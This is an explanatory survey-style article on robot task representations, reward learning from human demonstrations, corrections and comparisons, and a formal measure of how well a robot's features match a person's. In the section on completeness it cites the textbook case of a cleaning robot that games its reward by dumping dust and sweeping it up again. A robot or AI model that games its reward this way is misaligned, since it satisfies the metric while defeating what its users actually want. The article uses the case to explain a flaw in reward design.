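# How Robots Should Represent Tasks to Capture What People Care About

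## What a task representation is and why function may not be enough

A robot arm carrying a full mug of coffee to a table receives far more information than it can use, including camera images, its own joint angles, and the position of every nearby object. Its task representation is the set of aspects of these observations that it keeps and uses to choose or evaluate behaviour. Information left out of the representation cannot affect what the robot does.

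Suppose the arm can reach the table by two paths. The shorter path passes over an open laptop and the longer one goes round it. The robot succeeds on either path, because the mug arrives and no coffee spills, but the laptop's owner will care which one it takes. If the robot's representation includes the mug, the table and the length of the route, but not the laptop, the robot can distinguish the two paths only by their length.

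Roboticists have a small vocabulary for such cases. An observation is what the sensors deliver at a given moment. A feature is one measurable aspect of a situation or behaviour, such as the tilt of the mug or its distance from the laptop. A trajectory is the sequence of states, usually with the actions, that makes up one execution of the task, so each of the two paths gives one trajectory. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses actions from what it observes. A reward function scores situations or behaviours by how desirable they are. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use a mug-carrying arm as their running example and write the reward as a weighted sum:

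R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, each summed from start to finish, and θ is the reward weights, which set how much each feature counts. In an invented example, path length has a weight of −1 and time spent above the laptop has a weight of −2. The direct path has length 1.0 and spends 0.6 above the laptop, so its reward is −2.2. The detour has length 1.3 and spends no time above the laptop, so its reward is −1.3, which is higher. If the laptop feature is removed from the list, the direct path has the higher reward, at −1.0 compared with −1.3.

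### How robots learn from people

Only the person knows θ. Losey and colleagues point out that it differs between users and can change from day to day, so the robot has to infer it from what people do. A person can demonstrate the task by performing it or guiding the arm through it, correct the robot by pushing the arm while it moves, or compare two trajectories by watching both and picking the better one.

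Imitation learning copies the person's policy without using a reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the robot collects pairs of situations and human actions, and training brings the policy's action in each situation as close as possible to the human's. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, write this as minimising the squared distance between the two actions. This has the advantage of requiring no theory of why the person acted as they did, but the robot copies the person's mistakes along with their skill and has little guidance in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, add that errors compound once the policy departs from the demonstrations. A robot that has cloned the detour may keep following the same curve after somebody moves the laptop.

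Reward learning tries to recover the reasons, in the form of the reward function, and then plans with it. For that the robot needs a model of how a person's choices relate to what they value. The usual one treats people as noisily rational: they tend to choose what is better by their own lights, and they slip more often when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, express this with the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option c from a set of options C is

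P(c) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. Jeon and colleagues use the same formula for every kind of input, changing only the set of options and the rule that translates an option into robot trajectories, since only trajectories have rewards. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, and a comparison is a choice between two trajectories, so neither needs translating. A correction is a choice among all the pushes the person could have given, and the robot has to work out which trajectory each push corresponds to. The robot starts with a range of candidate reward functions and shifts its belief towards those that make the observed choice likely. *The Effect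 of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiment, that setting β too high is especially harmful. This makes sense, because a robot that assumes its teacher is nearly perfect will treat the teacher's mistakes as preferences.

With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it as P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j), where p_i is item i's hidden positive strength. If each strength is the exponential of a reward, the two models are the same. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the model to pairs of short video clips of behaviour, and compared the reward difference to the gap in Elo points that predicts which of two chess players will win. In the mug example, the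 detour's reward is higher by 0.9, so a person with β = 1 would pick it about 71 per cent of the time, and one with β = 5 about 99 per cent.

Because only the difference in reward matters, any feature with the same value in both options has no effect. In a small navigation task around a rug, described by Jeon and colleagues, comparing two routes that both reach the goal teaches the robot about the rug but not the goal. Comparing successful executions therefore gives the robot information about exactly what can vary among them, provided it has features for those differences.

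Corrections work in a similar way. In Losey and colleagues' method, the robot bends its planned trajectory to fit the person's push, then shifts each weight in proportion to how much the corresponding feature changed. If the push brings the mug closer to the table, closeness to the table gains weight. But people are clumsy with robot arms, and the same push may also tip the mug, in which case the robot changes its weight on tilt when the person didn't intend it to. To prevent this, they let each correction change only the weight of the feature the person most probably had in mind, though the robot can pick that feature only from its own list.

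### Functional features and preference features

A functional feature is one the robot needs to tell whether and how it can complete the task, such as where the table is or whether the gripper holds the mug. A preference feature, such as distance from the laptop in the example above, changes how good the behaviour is to a person even though the robot completes the task either way.

Robotics has mostly measured function. *RoboGrade* (2026), a benchmark built on about 2,300 recordings of real robots, argues that the usual score, the share of attempts that succeed, overlooks differences in how well the robot did the job. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists sixteen earlier benchmarks for robot manipulation and finds that none measures preference satisfaction. In *RoboArena* (2025), human evaluators gave two policies a success score on the same task and also said which they preferred.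 They sometimes clearly preferred one policy even when both got the same score. In one such case, both policies finished the whole task, but the evaluator preferred the one that did so on the first try. These examples don't show how often this happens, and most people would probably share that evaluator's preference, so a preference feature need not be specific to one person.

A robot can complete a task without doing it the way a person asked. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that maps images and instructions directly to robot actions. They trained it to follow requests about manner, such as gripping an object high or low, or passing an obstacle closely or widely. Then they adapted it to new tasks with ordinary demonstrations that were not labelled by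 manner. In simulation, the adapted model completed 88.0 per cent of its attempts and followed the request in 59.4 per cent. Each request had two possible values, so a model unaffected by the request would have matched it about half the time. When Hong and colleagues had the robot label the new demonstrations by manner before adapting the model, preference following rose above 80 per cent and task success barely changed, so a success score alone could hardly have distinguished the two models.

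The line between functional and preference features is not sharp, though. If a robot delivering a full mug of coffee tilts it past a certain angle, the coffee spills and the robot has failed. Well short of that angle, a mug that leans and sways can still make the person waiting for it uneasy. Tilt is therefore a functional feature over part of its range and a preference feature over the rest.

The line between function and preference also depends on how the task is worded. Avoiding the laptop is a preference if the instruction is "carry the mug to the table", but a condition of success if the instruction adds "and keep it away from the laptop". In a similar example from Peng and colleagues, a cautious user tells the robot to "throw away the can" and wants it to steer clear of electronics. The instruction doesn't mention a laptop or a drill, so a robot that derives its representation from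 the instruction alone will leave both out. Li and colleagues define a preference as a constraint on how the robot reaches the goal, independent of the goal itself. To keep the goal the same with and without the preference, they sometimes had to reword the instruction. Where a preference concerned which object to use, they made the wording more abstract so that it covered both the preferred choice and the ordinary one. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but it also shows that what counts as "functional" depends on how the task is stated. For a given statement of the task, the distinction identifies the part of good behaviour that a success score will miss.

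### The argument for matching the person's representation

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that a representation adequate for finishing tasks is not adequate for working with people. Their reasoning is roughly that people judge whether a robot has done well by their own representation of the task. This human representation covers the aspects of a situation that a person uses when doing or judging the task, and nobody can observe it directly. The usual ways of training a robot don't guarantee that its representation will match the human one, so they conclude that designers should work on the match explicitly, in addition to teaching the task.

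For a household robot the claim about judges is hard to dispute. Bobu and Peng imagine one person who wants coffee as fast as possible whatever the mess, and another who wants none of it spilled on the way through the kitchen. No fact about coffee makes either of them wrong. (Whether human judgement deserves the last word in every case is a different question.)

The claim about mismatch rests on how the learning methods work. In imitation learning, the person picks actions using their own representation, and the robot fits those actions using its own. In reward learning, the person's choices reflect their features, while the robot explains those choices with the features it has. Both methods assume that the robot's representation contains the person's. Bobu (2023) concedes in the dissertation *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that this often holds for some features, since almost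 any designer would think of efficiency and the orientation of the cup. The assumption is less safe for features such as how close the robot comes to the user, or whether it carries a full mug around an expensive laptop. People differ on whether these matter and on what "close" or "around" means, and the same person may answer differently in another room.

These premises show that a mismatch is possible, perhaps likely, but they do not establish the conclusion that working on the representation separately is the best way to fix it. Two rival positions reject that conclusion.

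The older view is that designers can write the features down. Hand-listed features have a long record in robot learning. They let a robot learn from little data, and anyone can read the list. For a machine that does one job for a few known users, a careful designer may well get the list right, or nearly right. The newer view is that a robot will learn the features itself if it has enough data. A robot that learns end to end, from camera images to actions, still has information about the laptop because the laptop is in the images. If the training data contain enough examples of people steering mugs around laptops, the network can learn the pattern without anyone naming it. Bobu and colleagues accept that raw observations can in principle contain everything the person's representation needs, but they doubt that anyone can collect data varied enough to cover every user, room and task. This disagreement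 is about how much data is needed and how much can be collected, and it can shift as models and datasets grow.

### What people keep in mind when they plan

All of this assumes that people do use a selective representation, fitted to the task at hand. The best evidence comes from psychology. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that a person facing a problem first settles on a construal, a simplified version that includes some of the causes and effects in the situation and ignores the rest. A good construal c scores high on

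value of c = U(plan made with c) − |c|

where U is how well the plan turns out in the real situation and |c| is the number of causes and effects the person has to think about. Their example is a living room. Somebody who wants to move the coffee table, and whose construal leaves out the couch, will make a simple plan and then back into the couch.

To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view. After each maze, participants used an eight-point scale to rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. As the model predicted, people reported high awareness of the obstacles that a good simplified plan would have to include, and low awareness of many others that were just as visible.

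To test whether people simply remember whatever lay near their route, the team designed mazes in which certain obstacles were far from the best route but mattered a great deal for finding it. They also replaced the ratings with a memory test, in which 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Two further groups took the same test without having planned anything. One group of 88 had only looked at the patterns, for as long as the original participants had studied the mazes, and another group of 80 had followed a trail of crumbs along somebody else's route. The model still explained part of what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for the memories of both groups, so looking and moving could not fully account for the result.

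People's actual construals depart from this optimum. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the data from Ho and colleagues and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. Awareness of an obstacle went up with awareness of its nearest neighbours, whether or not the obstacle mattered for the plan, as if attention covered too wide an area to pick out single obstacles. The size of the effect varied considerably from person to person. This variation supports the claim that people represent the same task differently, which a single fixed list of features cannot accommodate. The effect also means that a robot with a perfect copy of somebody's representation would represent some things only because they were near something important.

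The maze experiments are limited evidence for how people represent tasks involving objects like mugs. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which applies the same theory to driving, notes that the earlier human studies used simple, discrete settings. Participants were also planning their own moves, and only reaching the goal in few steps mattered, so every relevant obstacle was a functional feature. The theory can also account for preferences. If damage to a laptop counts in U, a construal that ignores the laptop leads to worse plans and loses value. But the maze experiments did not test this, or how people judge someone else's behaviour.

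*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the second point. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes that she knows every available route will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues recreated this situation in simple mazes with passages that a walker might not know about, and gave the walkers' routes to two reward-learning programs. One inferred only a reward, and the other also inferred what the walker had noticed. When the walker did not know about the passages, the first program confidently inferred the wrong goal. The second inferred the right one, although the walker had reached it in only one of three runs. A hundred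 human participants saw the same routes and gave answers that resembled the second program's. The first program had the complete map, including the passages, and failed because it assumed that the walker had the same map.

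## A formal measure of how well a robot's representation matches a person's

Rane and colleagues could say exactly how the program's map differed from the walker's because they had drawn the mazes themselves. Nobody can compare a person's mental picture of a kitchen with a robot's so directly. A designer who wants to know which of two robots matches the person better therefore needs a definition of matching. Bobu and colleagues offer one in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots learn representations, found little work that addressed the match directly, and wrote down a formula for comparing existing methods.

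The formula combines four requirements. A representation should be complete, capturing everything the person's objective depends on. The standard example of failure is a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. Its best plan is to dump the dust and sweep it up again, and if it represents only the amount collected, no reward built on that can describe a clean floor. A representation should also be minimal, leaving out whatever the objective doesn't depend on. If every demonstrated detour around a laptop happened to pass a window, a robot that represents the window may learn to steer by it and will then go wrong when someone moves the laptop to another table.

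The other two demands concern the people involved. A person should be able to teach the representation with little time and effort. (With unlimited effort, people could demonstrate every task in every room for every user, and a large neural network could fit the result.) People should also be able to inspect what the robot represents, for safety, legal and usability reasons.

### From two sets of observations to one number

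The robot and the person share a world whose state at any moment is s. Neither observes all of s. The robot receives observations o_R from its cameras and joint sensors, and the person receives observations o_H through their eyes and ears. A single observation rarely gives enough information about the state, so both rely on a history of observations.

The function φ_R selects from the robot's history to form the robot's representation, and φ_H does the same for the person. Bobu and colleagues give the example of somebody deciding whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape. The person looks at both from different angles and builds a rough three-dimensional model. These views are o_H, and the model is φ_H(o_H).

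Comparing camera pixels with signals from a retina would make little sense. But both sets of observations come from the same states, so for each state one can ask whether the robot's representation is enough to work out the person's. The measure of alignment, ψ, puts a number on this:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

F is a matrix that translates the robot's numbers into estimates of the person's. The formula sums the squared differences between estimate and truth over all sequences of states, using the F that makes the sum smallest. This smallest sum is the recovery error. The last term is a penalty of λ for each of the dim(Φ_R) numbers in the robot's representation, and it applies even when the robot recovers the person's features exactly. Both terms are subtracted, so scores are negative, and the ideal robot representation has the highest ψ.

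The measure accounts for completeness through the recovery error and for minimality through the penalty per number. It accounts for ease of teaching by requiring F to be linear, so each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the robot's numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose a person uses two features to judge how a robot carries a mug, the mug's tilt t and its closeness l to the laptop. Each feature is either 0 or 1, so there are four states. Robot A represents only tilt. Robot B represents tilt, closeness and the colour of the wall, which the person doesn't care about. Robot C represents tilt and closeness.

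| Robot | Represents | Recovery error | ψ at λ = 0.1 | ψ at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t | 1.5 | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| B | t, l, wall colour | 0 | −0.3 | −6 |
| C | t, l | 0 | −0.2 | −4 |

Robots B and C recover both features exactly, B by giving the wall colour a weight of zero. Robot A recovers tilt, t, but has to guess closeness from it, and the best linear guess is t/2. When t is 0, the guess is 0, which is right in one state and off by 1 in the other. When t is 1, the guess is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in both states. The squared errors are 0, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, for a total of 1.5.

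When λ is 0.1, the ranking is sensible. When λ is 2, robot A ranks first, although it cannot distinguish a path over the laptop from a path around it. The ranking changes at λ = 1.5, above which the penalty for the second number exceeds the error it removes. Above 2.5, the best robot is one that represents nothing, because its error of 4 is less than the combined error and penalty of a robot that represents even one number.

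The example also shows why F has to be linear. A fourth robot could encode both features in the single number t + 2l, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the four states. If F could be any function, a lookup rule could recover both features without error, and this robot would score −0.1, higher than robot C. The best linear F leaves an error of about 1.07, which lowers the score to −1.17. The number contains both features, but a reward that weighs tilt against closeness would be hard to learn from it.

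Bobu and colleagues frame the argument in terms of labels, the feature values a person provides. The obvious way to find the translation is to collect labels in a range of situations and fit a function to them. A flexible function needs many labels before it is reliable in new situations. Theorists measure the flexibility of a class of functions in several ways, and Bobu and colleagues use linearity as a workable stand-in, citing experimental work that does the same. A larger representation also leaves more to estimate. If the person uses four features, F has 8,000 entries when the robot keeps 2,000 raw numbers and 24 when its representation has six numbers.

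The measure has no separate term for interpretability. Bobu and colleagues argue that interpretability takes little extra work once recovery is easy. A robot with a good estimate of F can show the person situations labelled with their translated feature values, and the person can check whether the labels are right. They add that the labels must be understandable and that this may require further tools, such as language or pictures, which could take considerable work.

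The formula can also cover several people. The robot can aim for the union of everyone's features, match each person separately, or start with the union and specialise. The union lowers the ψ score for anyone who doesn't care about every feature in it. For example, if one member of a household minds noise and another doesn't, the union includes noise, which lowers the robot's score for the second person by λ.

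### Four kinds of representation

Designers choose a type of representation and have the robot learn one of that type, since no method finds the best φ_R by searching through all possible functions. Bobu and colleagues group these types into four categories and rate them against the demands, roughly as follows.

| Type | Completeness | Size | Ease of recovery | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
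| Raw observations | Complete if the sensors pick up enough | Very large | Hard | Very low |
| Feature set | May lack features | One number per feature | Easy if complete and short, hard if incomplete | High |
| Feature embedding | Depends on training, better with human supervision | Small, fixed by the designer | Easy if training captured the right information | Some, for the designer |
| Graph | May lack parts or links | Links can grow with the square of the parts | Easy if complete and small, hard if incomplete | High |

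A robot that learns straight from raw observations has an identity representation, because φ_R returns its input unchanged. The designer doesn't have to choose features, but the person has to provide much more data. The survey cites studies from 2018 in which good end-to-end performance could take thousands of demonstrations per task. Meta-learning trains the robot on many tasks first, so that it can adapt quickly to a new one with less data. But the training tasks have to resemble the later ones, so the designer must specify a range of tasks by hand instead of features.

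The low rating for this type depends on measuring the representation at the input. That is fair for raw pixels but much less clearly fair for a network trained end to end, which computes a great deal between image and action. One of its inner layers might encode tilt and laptop distance in a form that a linear F could read, and a measurement at the input would miss this.

Feature sets, by contrast, need less data, but only if they contain the right features. If a feature is missing, the robot misinterprets what people teach it, and if there are too many, it again relies on spurious ones. Designers can handle extra features by selecting a subset. For missing features, they can detect the gap and teach the robot a new feature, which takes more human effort.

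A feature embedding is a short vector that a neural network learns as a whole, so its components need not correspond to anything nameable. Some methods train it without human labels, on a proxy task such as reconstructing the image or predicting what happens next. The hope is that the network will learn what matters by doing the proxy task, but there is no particular reason for this to match what matters to a person. For example, a network that reconstructs a kitchen scene must capture the wall colour as much as the laptop, even if the person cares only about the laptop. Other methods have people supervise the embedding, for instance by labelling examples, which makes a match more likely but takes people's time.

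Graphs store parts and the links between them. A knowledge graph can record that the mug is on the table, which helps a robot interpret a vague command. A hierarchical task network breaks a job into smaller jobs, and a Bayesian network records which variables depend on which. People can read all of these, and planning with them can be fast and reliable. Building them is laborious, since ten parts allow 45 pairwise links and twenty allow 190. If a basic step in a task hierarchy fails, the graph may not contain enough information for the robot to recover. Also, ψ multiplies φ_R by a matrix, so a graph must be converted into a list of numbers before ψ can be applied to it. The survey's measured comparisons do not include graphs.

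Bobu and colleagues conclude that better structure gives a better match and always requires more human effort, whether in providing task data, building the structure, or designing proxy tasks. This seems right for the methods they review, but "always" is a strong word to use about a field that was still changing fast.

### What the measurements show

The survey cites three earlier studies as evidence. They measured something like ψ but did not use the formula itself, and the differences affect how much the studies prove.

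The least closely related measure comes from Tucker, Zhou and Shah's *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play*. According to the survey, the paper finds that an embedding trained on human task data and proxy tasks is up to 60 per cent better aligned than raw observations. The paper itself describes a rather different experiment, in which Tucker and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the internal encodings of partner networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits or predicting which bolt location a hand was reaching for. They measured the squared distance between the two encodings of the same input, divided by the average distance between encodings of randomly paired inputs. They compared two training methods, both of which learned an embedding from a few examples of the partner's encodings. The method that also used a second network to check whether the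 new encodings looked like the partner's came closer on all four tasks.

The partner in that experiment was a machine, and neither method worked from raw observations. Tucker and colleagues say they could not apply the distance to people, because nobody can read off a person's encoding as a list of numbers. For people, they used a "pragmatic" measure, giving one partner's encodings to the other and counting how often the resulting classification was correct. This test works with people, but it is coarser because two different encodings can lead to the same answer.

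Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, come closer to the mug example. They taught a robot arm up to three features one at a time (distance from the table, from a laptop and from a person) by guiding it from places where a feature was strong to places where it was weak. They then used a few demonstrations to teach it how to combine the features into a reward. They compared this method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations alone, using 27 raw numbers as input. For the three-feature task, the network received 30 demonstrations, while the feature-based robot received up to ten guided movements per feature and three demonstrations.

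When experts taught the real robot arm, the feature-based reward was closer to the true reward than the network's was. Its error was about a third as large, according to the survey. The gap was widest in tasks that combined features. When only the table mattered, the network eventually learned a good reward too.

The researchers then tested features that novices had taught in an online simulator by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot had to combine several of these noisy features, it no longer reliably outperformed the network. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues advise caution about this result, with some reason, since the network still had expert demonstrations from the physical arm and the pandemic had ruled out teaching novices in person. In a separate test where the robot lacked only one feature and knew the others, even the novices' version beat the network. A poorly taught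 feature therefore doesn't always cancel the benefit, but errors in several features at once can.

This study measured error in the reward, not failure to recover the person's features. A robot that stored only the sum t + l would get every reward right for a person who minded tilt and closeness equally. Its recovery error would still be 1, and it could no longer get every reward right if the person began to mind one more than the other. Because the study weighted features equally in its multi-feature tasks, it could not fully distinguish a good representation from one that only summarized a single reward.

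Feature prediction error, which Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use in *SIRL*, is the closest match to ψ and essentially the same as its first term. They froze each trained embedding, added a linear layer, and tested how well it predicted four known features on trajectories not used to fit the layer. One embedding learned from simulated people who picked the two most similar of three trajectories. With enough of these answers, it predicted the features better than every alternative, including an unsupervised embedding and several that had learned from people's preferences. This held both in a small grid world and on a simulated arm with 2,037 input numbers.

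Another alternative, an untrained network with random weights, often did better than the preference-trained embeddings. Bobu, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because preference training can pick up features that merely correlate with the preferences it has seen, whereas a random network has no such bias. A robot can get a respectable score on linear recovery without having learned anything about the person, because a random mixture of the inputs may preserve much of what the person uses.

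Bobu and colleagues later replotted the data from the two robot-arm studies using ψ itself, with λ at 0.0001 and the true features known, and found the same pattern. Well-taught feature sets scored above the identity representation, and the gap shrank as more of the features became noisy. Human-supervised embeddings scored above both unsupervised ones and the identity, but their scores dropped when they had too little data. On the arm, unsupervised embeddings did about as well as the identity or slightly worse. They did better in the far simpler grid world.

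This is a reanalysis of the same data, so it adds no independent support. At that value of λ, going from 27 raw numbers to three features lowers the size penalty by 0.0024, so the penalty could have changed the order only where errors were nearly equal. The identity label is also puzzling in the second case, because none of the baselines described in *SIRL* uses raw observations as its representation. Together, the studies give decent evidence that well-taught features help a robot arm learn a reward from limited data, but much weaker evidence for a general ranking of the four types.

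### Problems with the definition

The most serious difficulty is that φ_H is hidden. The reanalysis could compute ψ because the researchers had decided in advance which features counted. Even in the *SIRL* user study, where ten real people answered the questions, the researchers first told participants about the two features of interest, and they acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. In a real home, a designer would have to infer φ_H from only a person's answers and actions before scoring anything against it.

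The designer chooses λ, and the formula gives no guidance on its value. A value that suits one test may not suit another, because the recovery error is summed over states while the penalty for size does not depend on the number of states. In the earlier example of three robots at λ = 2, letting the wall colour vary as well makes eight states. Robot A's error doubles to 3 and its score falls to −5. Robot C stays at −4 and now has the highest score, although the person, the robots and λ are unchanged. Averaging the error over states would remove this particular problem, and Tucker and colleagues used a normalised distance that does so.

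Counting dimensions is also a crude way to detect irrelevance. ψ applies the same penalty, λ, to every number, whether it encodes the wall colour, a second copy of tilt, or a crack in the mug that the person hasn't noticed. People's knowledge is often incomplete, and ψ treats anything beyond it as surplus. But a robot that stores tilt with a trace of wall colour mixed in still uses one number, so the only added penalty is a slightly larger recovery error. An irrelevant feature is dangerous mainly because the robot may rely on it after a handful of demonstrations in which it happened to vary with the person's choices. That risk depends on the demonstrations, which ψ doesn't include.

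Squared error also ignores how much each feature matters to the person. A robot that represents only tilt and a robot that represents only closeness to the laptop get the same score, even if the person would accept any amount of tilting but no hovering over the laptop. The choice of units adds to the problem, since measuring the person's tilt feature from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 makes the error from missing it a hundred times larger. Weighting each feature by its importance to the person would be the natural fix, but those importances are the reward weights, which the robot is supposed to learn afterwards and which vary between people and tasks.

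Bobu and colleagues concede that they have no practical method for solving the optimisation. They argue that the formula still helps researchers see what existing methods approximate and borrow tools from elsewhere. Their example is the information bottleneck, which compresses a signal while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. It would replace the count of dimensions with a measure of how much information the representation retains, which is closer to what minimality was meant to express. This is a reasonable defence of a definition, but ψ remains more useful for thinking about robots than for testing them.

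### How it fits with other measures

Other fields have compared representations for much longer. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey whose coauthors include Bobu and Peng, uses one scheme to describe work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. In this scheme, researchers choose the data to present, the two systems to compare, the measurements to take from each, a way to turn the measurements into embeddings, and an alignment function that produces the score. They may want to measure alignment, bring two representations into a shared space, or make one system more like the other.

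In this scheme, ψ is mostly an alignment function. It sums over all states and takes φ_H as given, so it doesn't specify which data to use or what to measure on the person, and both choices matter a great deal. If the designer tests the three robots only in situations where the mug is level and far from the laptop, or tilted and close to it, tilt predicts closeness perfectly. Robot A then has no error, and at λ = 0.1 it beats robot C. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn about this kind of confounding. Shape and texture go together in natural photographs, which can hide the fact that people and neural networks rely on them differently. They advise combining natural examples with controlled ones that vary such features independently.

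A person's representation, φ_H, is hidden, but it can be estimated with methods psychologists use to study systems they cannot look inside. For example, people can judge which items are similar, or reproduce a pattern repeatedly until their own expectations show in the result. These estimates contain errors, and the methods treat the representation as fixed, although it shifts with attention and context.

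The scheme also separates symmetric measures from directional ones. ψ is directional because it measures whether the person's features can be derived from the robot's, not the reverse. This direction suits a robot that serves a person, because the robot may need joint angles that the person never thinks about. Representational similarity analysis, a common symmetric alternative, lists each system's distances between all pairs of situations and then correlates the two lists.

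The two approaches can disagree. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine a system that devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. The two are identical under regression, which is what F does, but very different under similarity analysis. In the mug example, a robot that represents 10t and l, scaling tilt up tenfold, has a recovery error of zero and ties with robot C under ψ. Yet correlating squared distances across the six pairs of states gives it 0.51, barely above the 0.50 of robot A, which has no laptop feature. Here ψ is the more useful measure if the robot can adjust its weights freely. With very few demonstrations, however, the robot with tenfold tilt may well be slower to learn that closeness matters, in which case its low correlation reflects a real disadvantage.

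Fitting a translation can also overstate alignment. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a study in which most unmodified computer-vision models matched human similarity judgements poorly, but a learned linear transformation could narrow the gap. Such models would already count as well aligned under ψ, because ψ is calculated after applying the best F. When a representation has more numbers than there are test situations, a linear map can usually fit the answers perfectly and still fail on the next case, so the separate test trajectories in *SIRL* were important.

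Some robotics papers use "alignment" to mean a different comparison. *HARP-VLA* (2026) matches features from videos of people with features from videos of robots, so that a human movement and the equivalent robot movement are close together in the feature space. It reports the distance between these pairs. It also tests whether the correct match can be found among other candidates, because small distances alone would not show that the space still distinguishes one demonstration from another. This matching can help a robot learn from human video, but it doesn't establish that the robot represents what the person in the video cared about.

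A higher ψ does not guarantee better learning, either. Muttenthaler and colleagues report a result by Sucholutsky and Griffiths on models that learn new tasks from a few examples. Models did well when their representations were either very close to people's or very far from them, and worst when they were in between. The study did not test robots or measure whether people liked the outcome. Still, the result means that the case for alignment in robotics has to rest on what happens to a robot's behaviour when a feature is missing.

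## What a missing feature does to learning, and how a robot can notice it

The laptop's owner sees the arm carrying a full mug over the laptop and pushes the arm aside. Few people push in a perfectly straight line, and the robot's hand also sinks a little. Suppose the robot represents only two features, path length and height above the table. Because it has no feature for distance from the laptop, it registers only a longer path and a lower hand.

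The usual update rule shifts each weight in proportion to the change in its feature:

θ_new = θ + α · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

Here α is the step size. In an invented example, the planned path has length 1.0 and height 0.5, the corrected path has length 1.1 and height 0.3, and α is 1. The weights start at −1 on length and 0 on height, and the update changes them to −0.9 and −0.2. The robot now prefers to carry things low, so the next time it carries a mug over the laptop, it will hold it closer to the keyboard. Letting each push change only one weight doesn't help, because the robot would pick height, the feature that changed most.

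*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. A person pushes the robot's arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for the distance between the two. It detects a change in its distance from the table and learns to move closer to the table.

More pushes don't fix the error, because no setting of the two weights will make the robot avoid laptops. If the hand sinks every time, the weight on height keeps falling. If it sinks on some pushes and rises on others, the changes roughly cancel out and the robot learns nothing. Keeping a probability for every candidate reward function doesn't help either. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods compare the candidates with each other but don't test whether any of them is right.

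Even a robot that can learn new features may need a different kind of input. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested several models in a scene where the robot should avoid a laptop but the cup beside it didn't matter. They taught the models by moving the arm away from the laptop, which also moved it away from the cup. Even with more of these movements, every model learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, and none tied the new feature to the laptop.

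The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, so only the laptop's new position could explain the edit. One model, whose inputs describe the gripper's position relative to each object, now learned a feature close to the true one. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method still couldn't link the feature to the laptop. Better examples therefore helped only when the model could represent what they showed. The researchers produced all the training examples themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would find this way of teaching natural.

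### How much a hidden feature can cost

A missing feature isn't always harmful. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the possible harm with a quantity they call the teaching risk. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features and scale the weights w to have length 1. The learner has only the features that a matrix A produces from the full list. The teaching risk is

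ρ(A; w) = max ⟨w, v⟩ over every v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in the true features that leaves the learner's features unchanged. The teaching risk is therefore the largest difference in reward that such a change of size 1 can cause. It ranges from 0 to 1.

In the earlier mug example, path length had a weight of −1 and time above the laptop had a weight of −2. Scaled to length 1, these are about −0.45 and −0.89. A robot that represents only path length has a teaching risk of 0.89, and one that represents only time above the laptop has a risk of 0.45. Unlike ψ, this measure accounts for how much the person cares about each feature. However, calculating it requires the true weights, which the robot doesn't know.

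If the robot matches the teacher's behaviour exactly on the features it has, the difference in true reward between them obeys

|reward gap| ≤ ρ · ‖μ_T − μ_L‖

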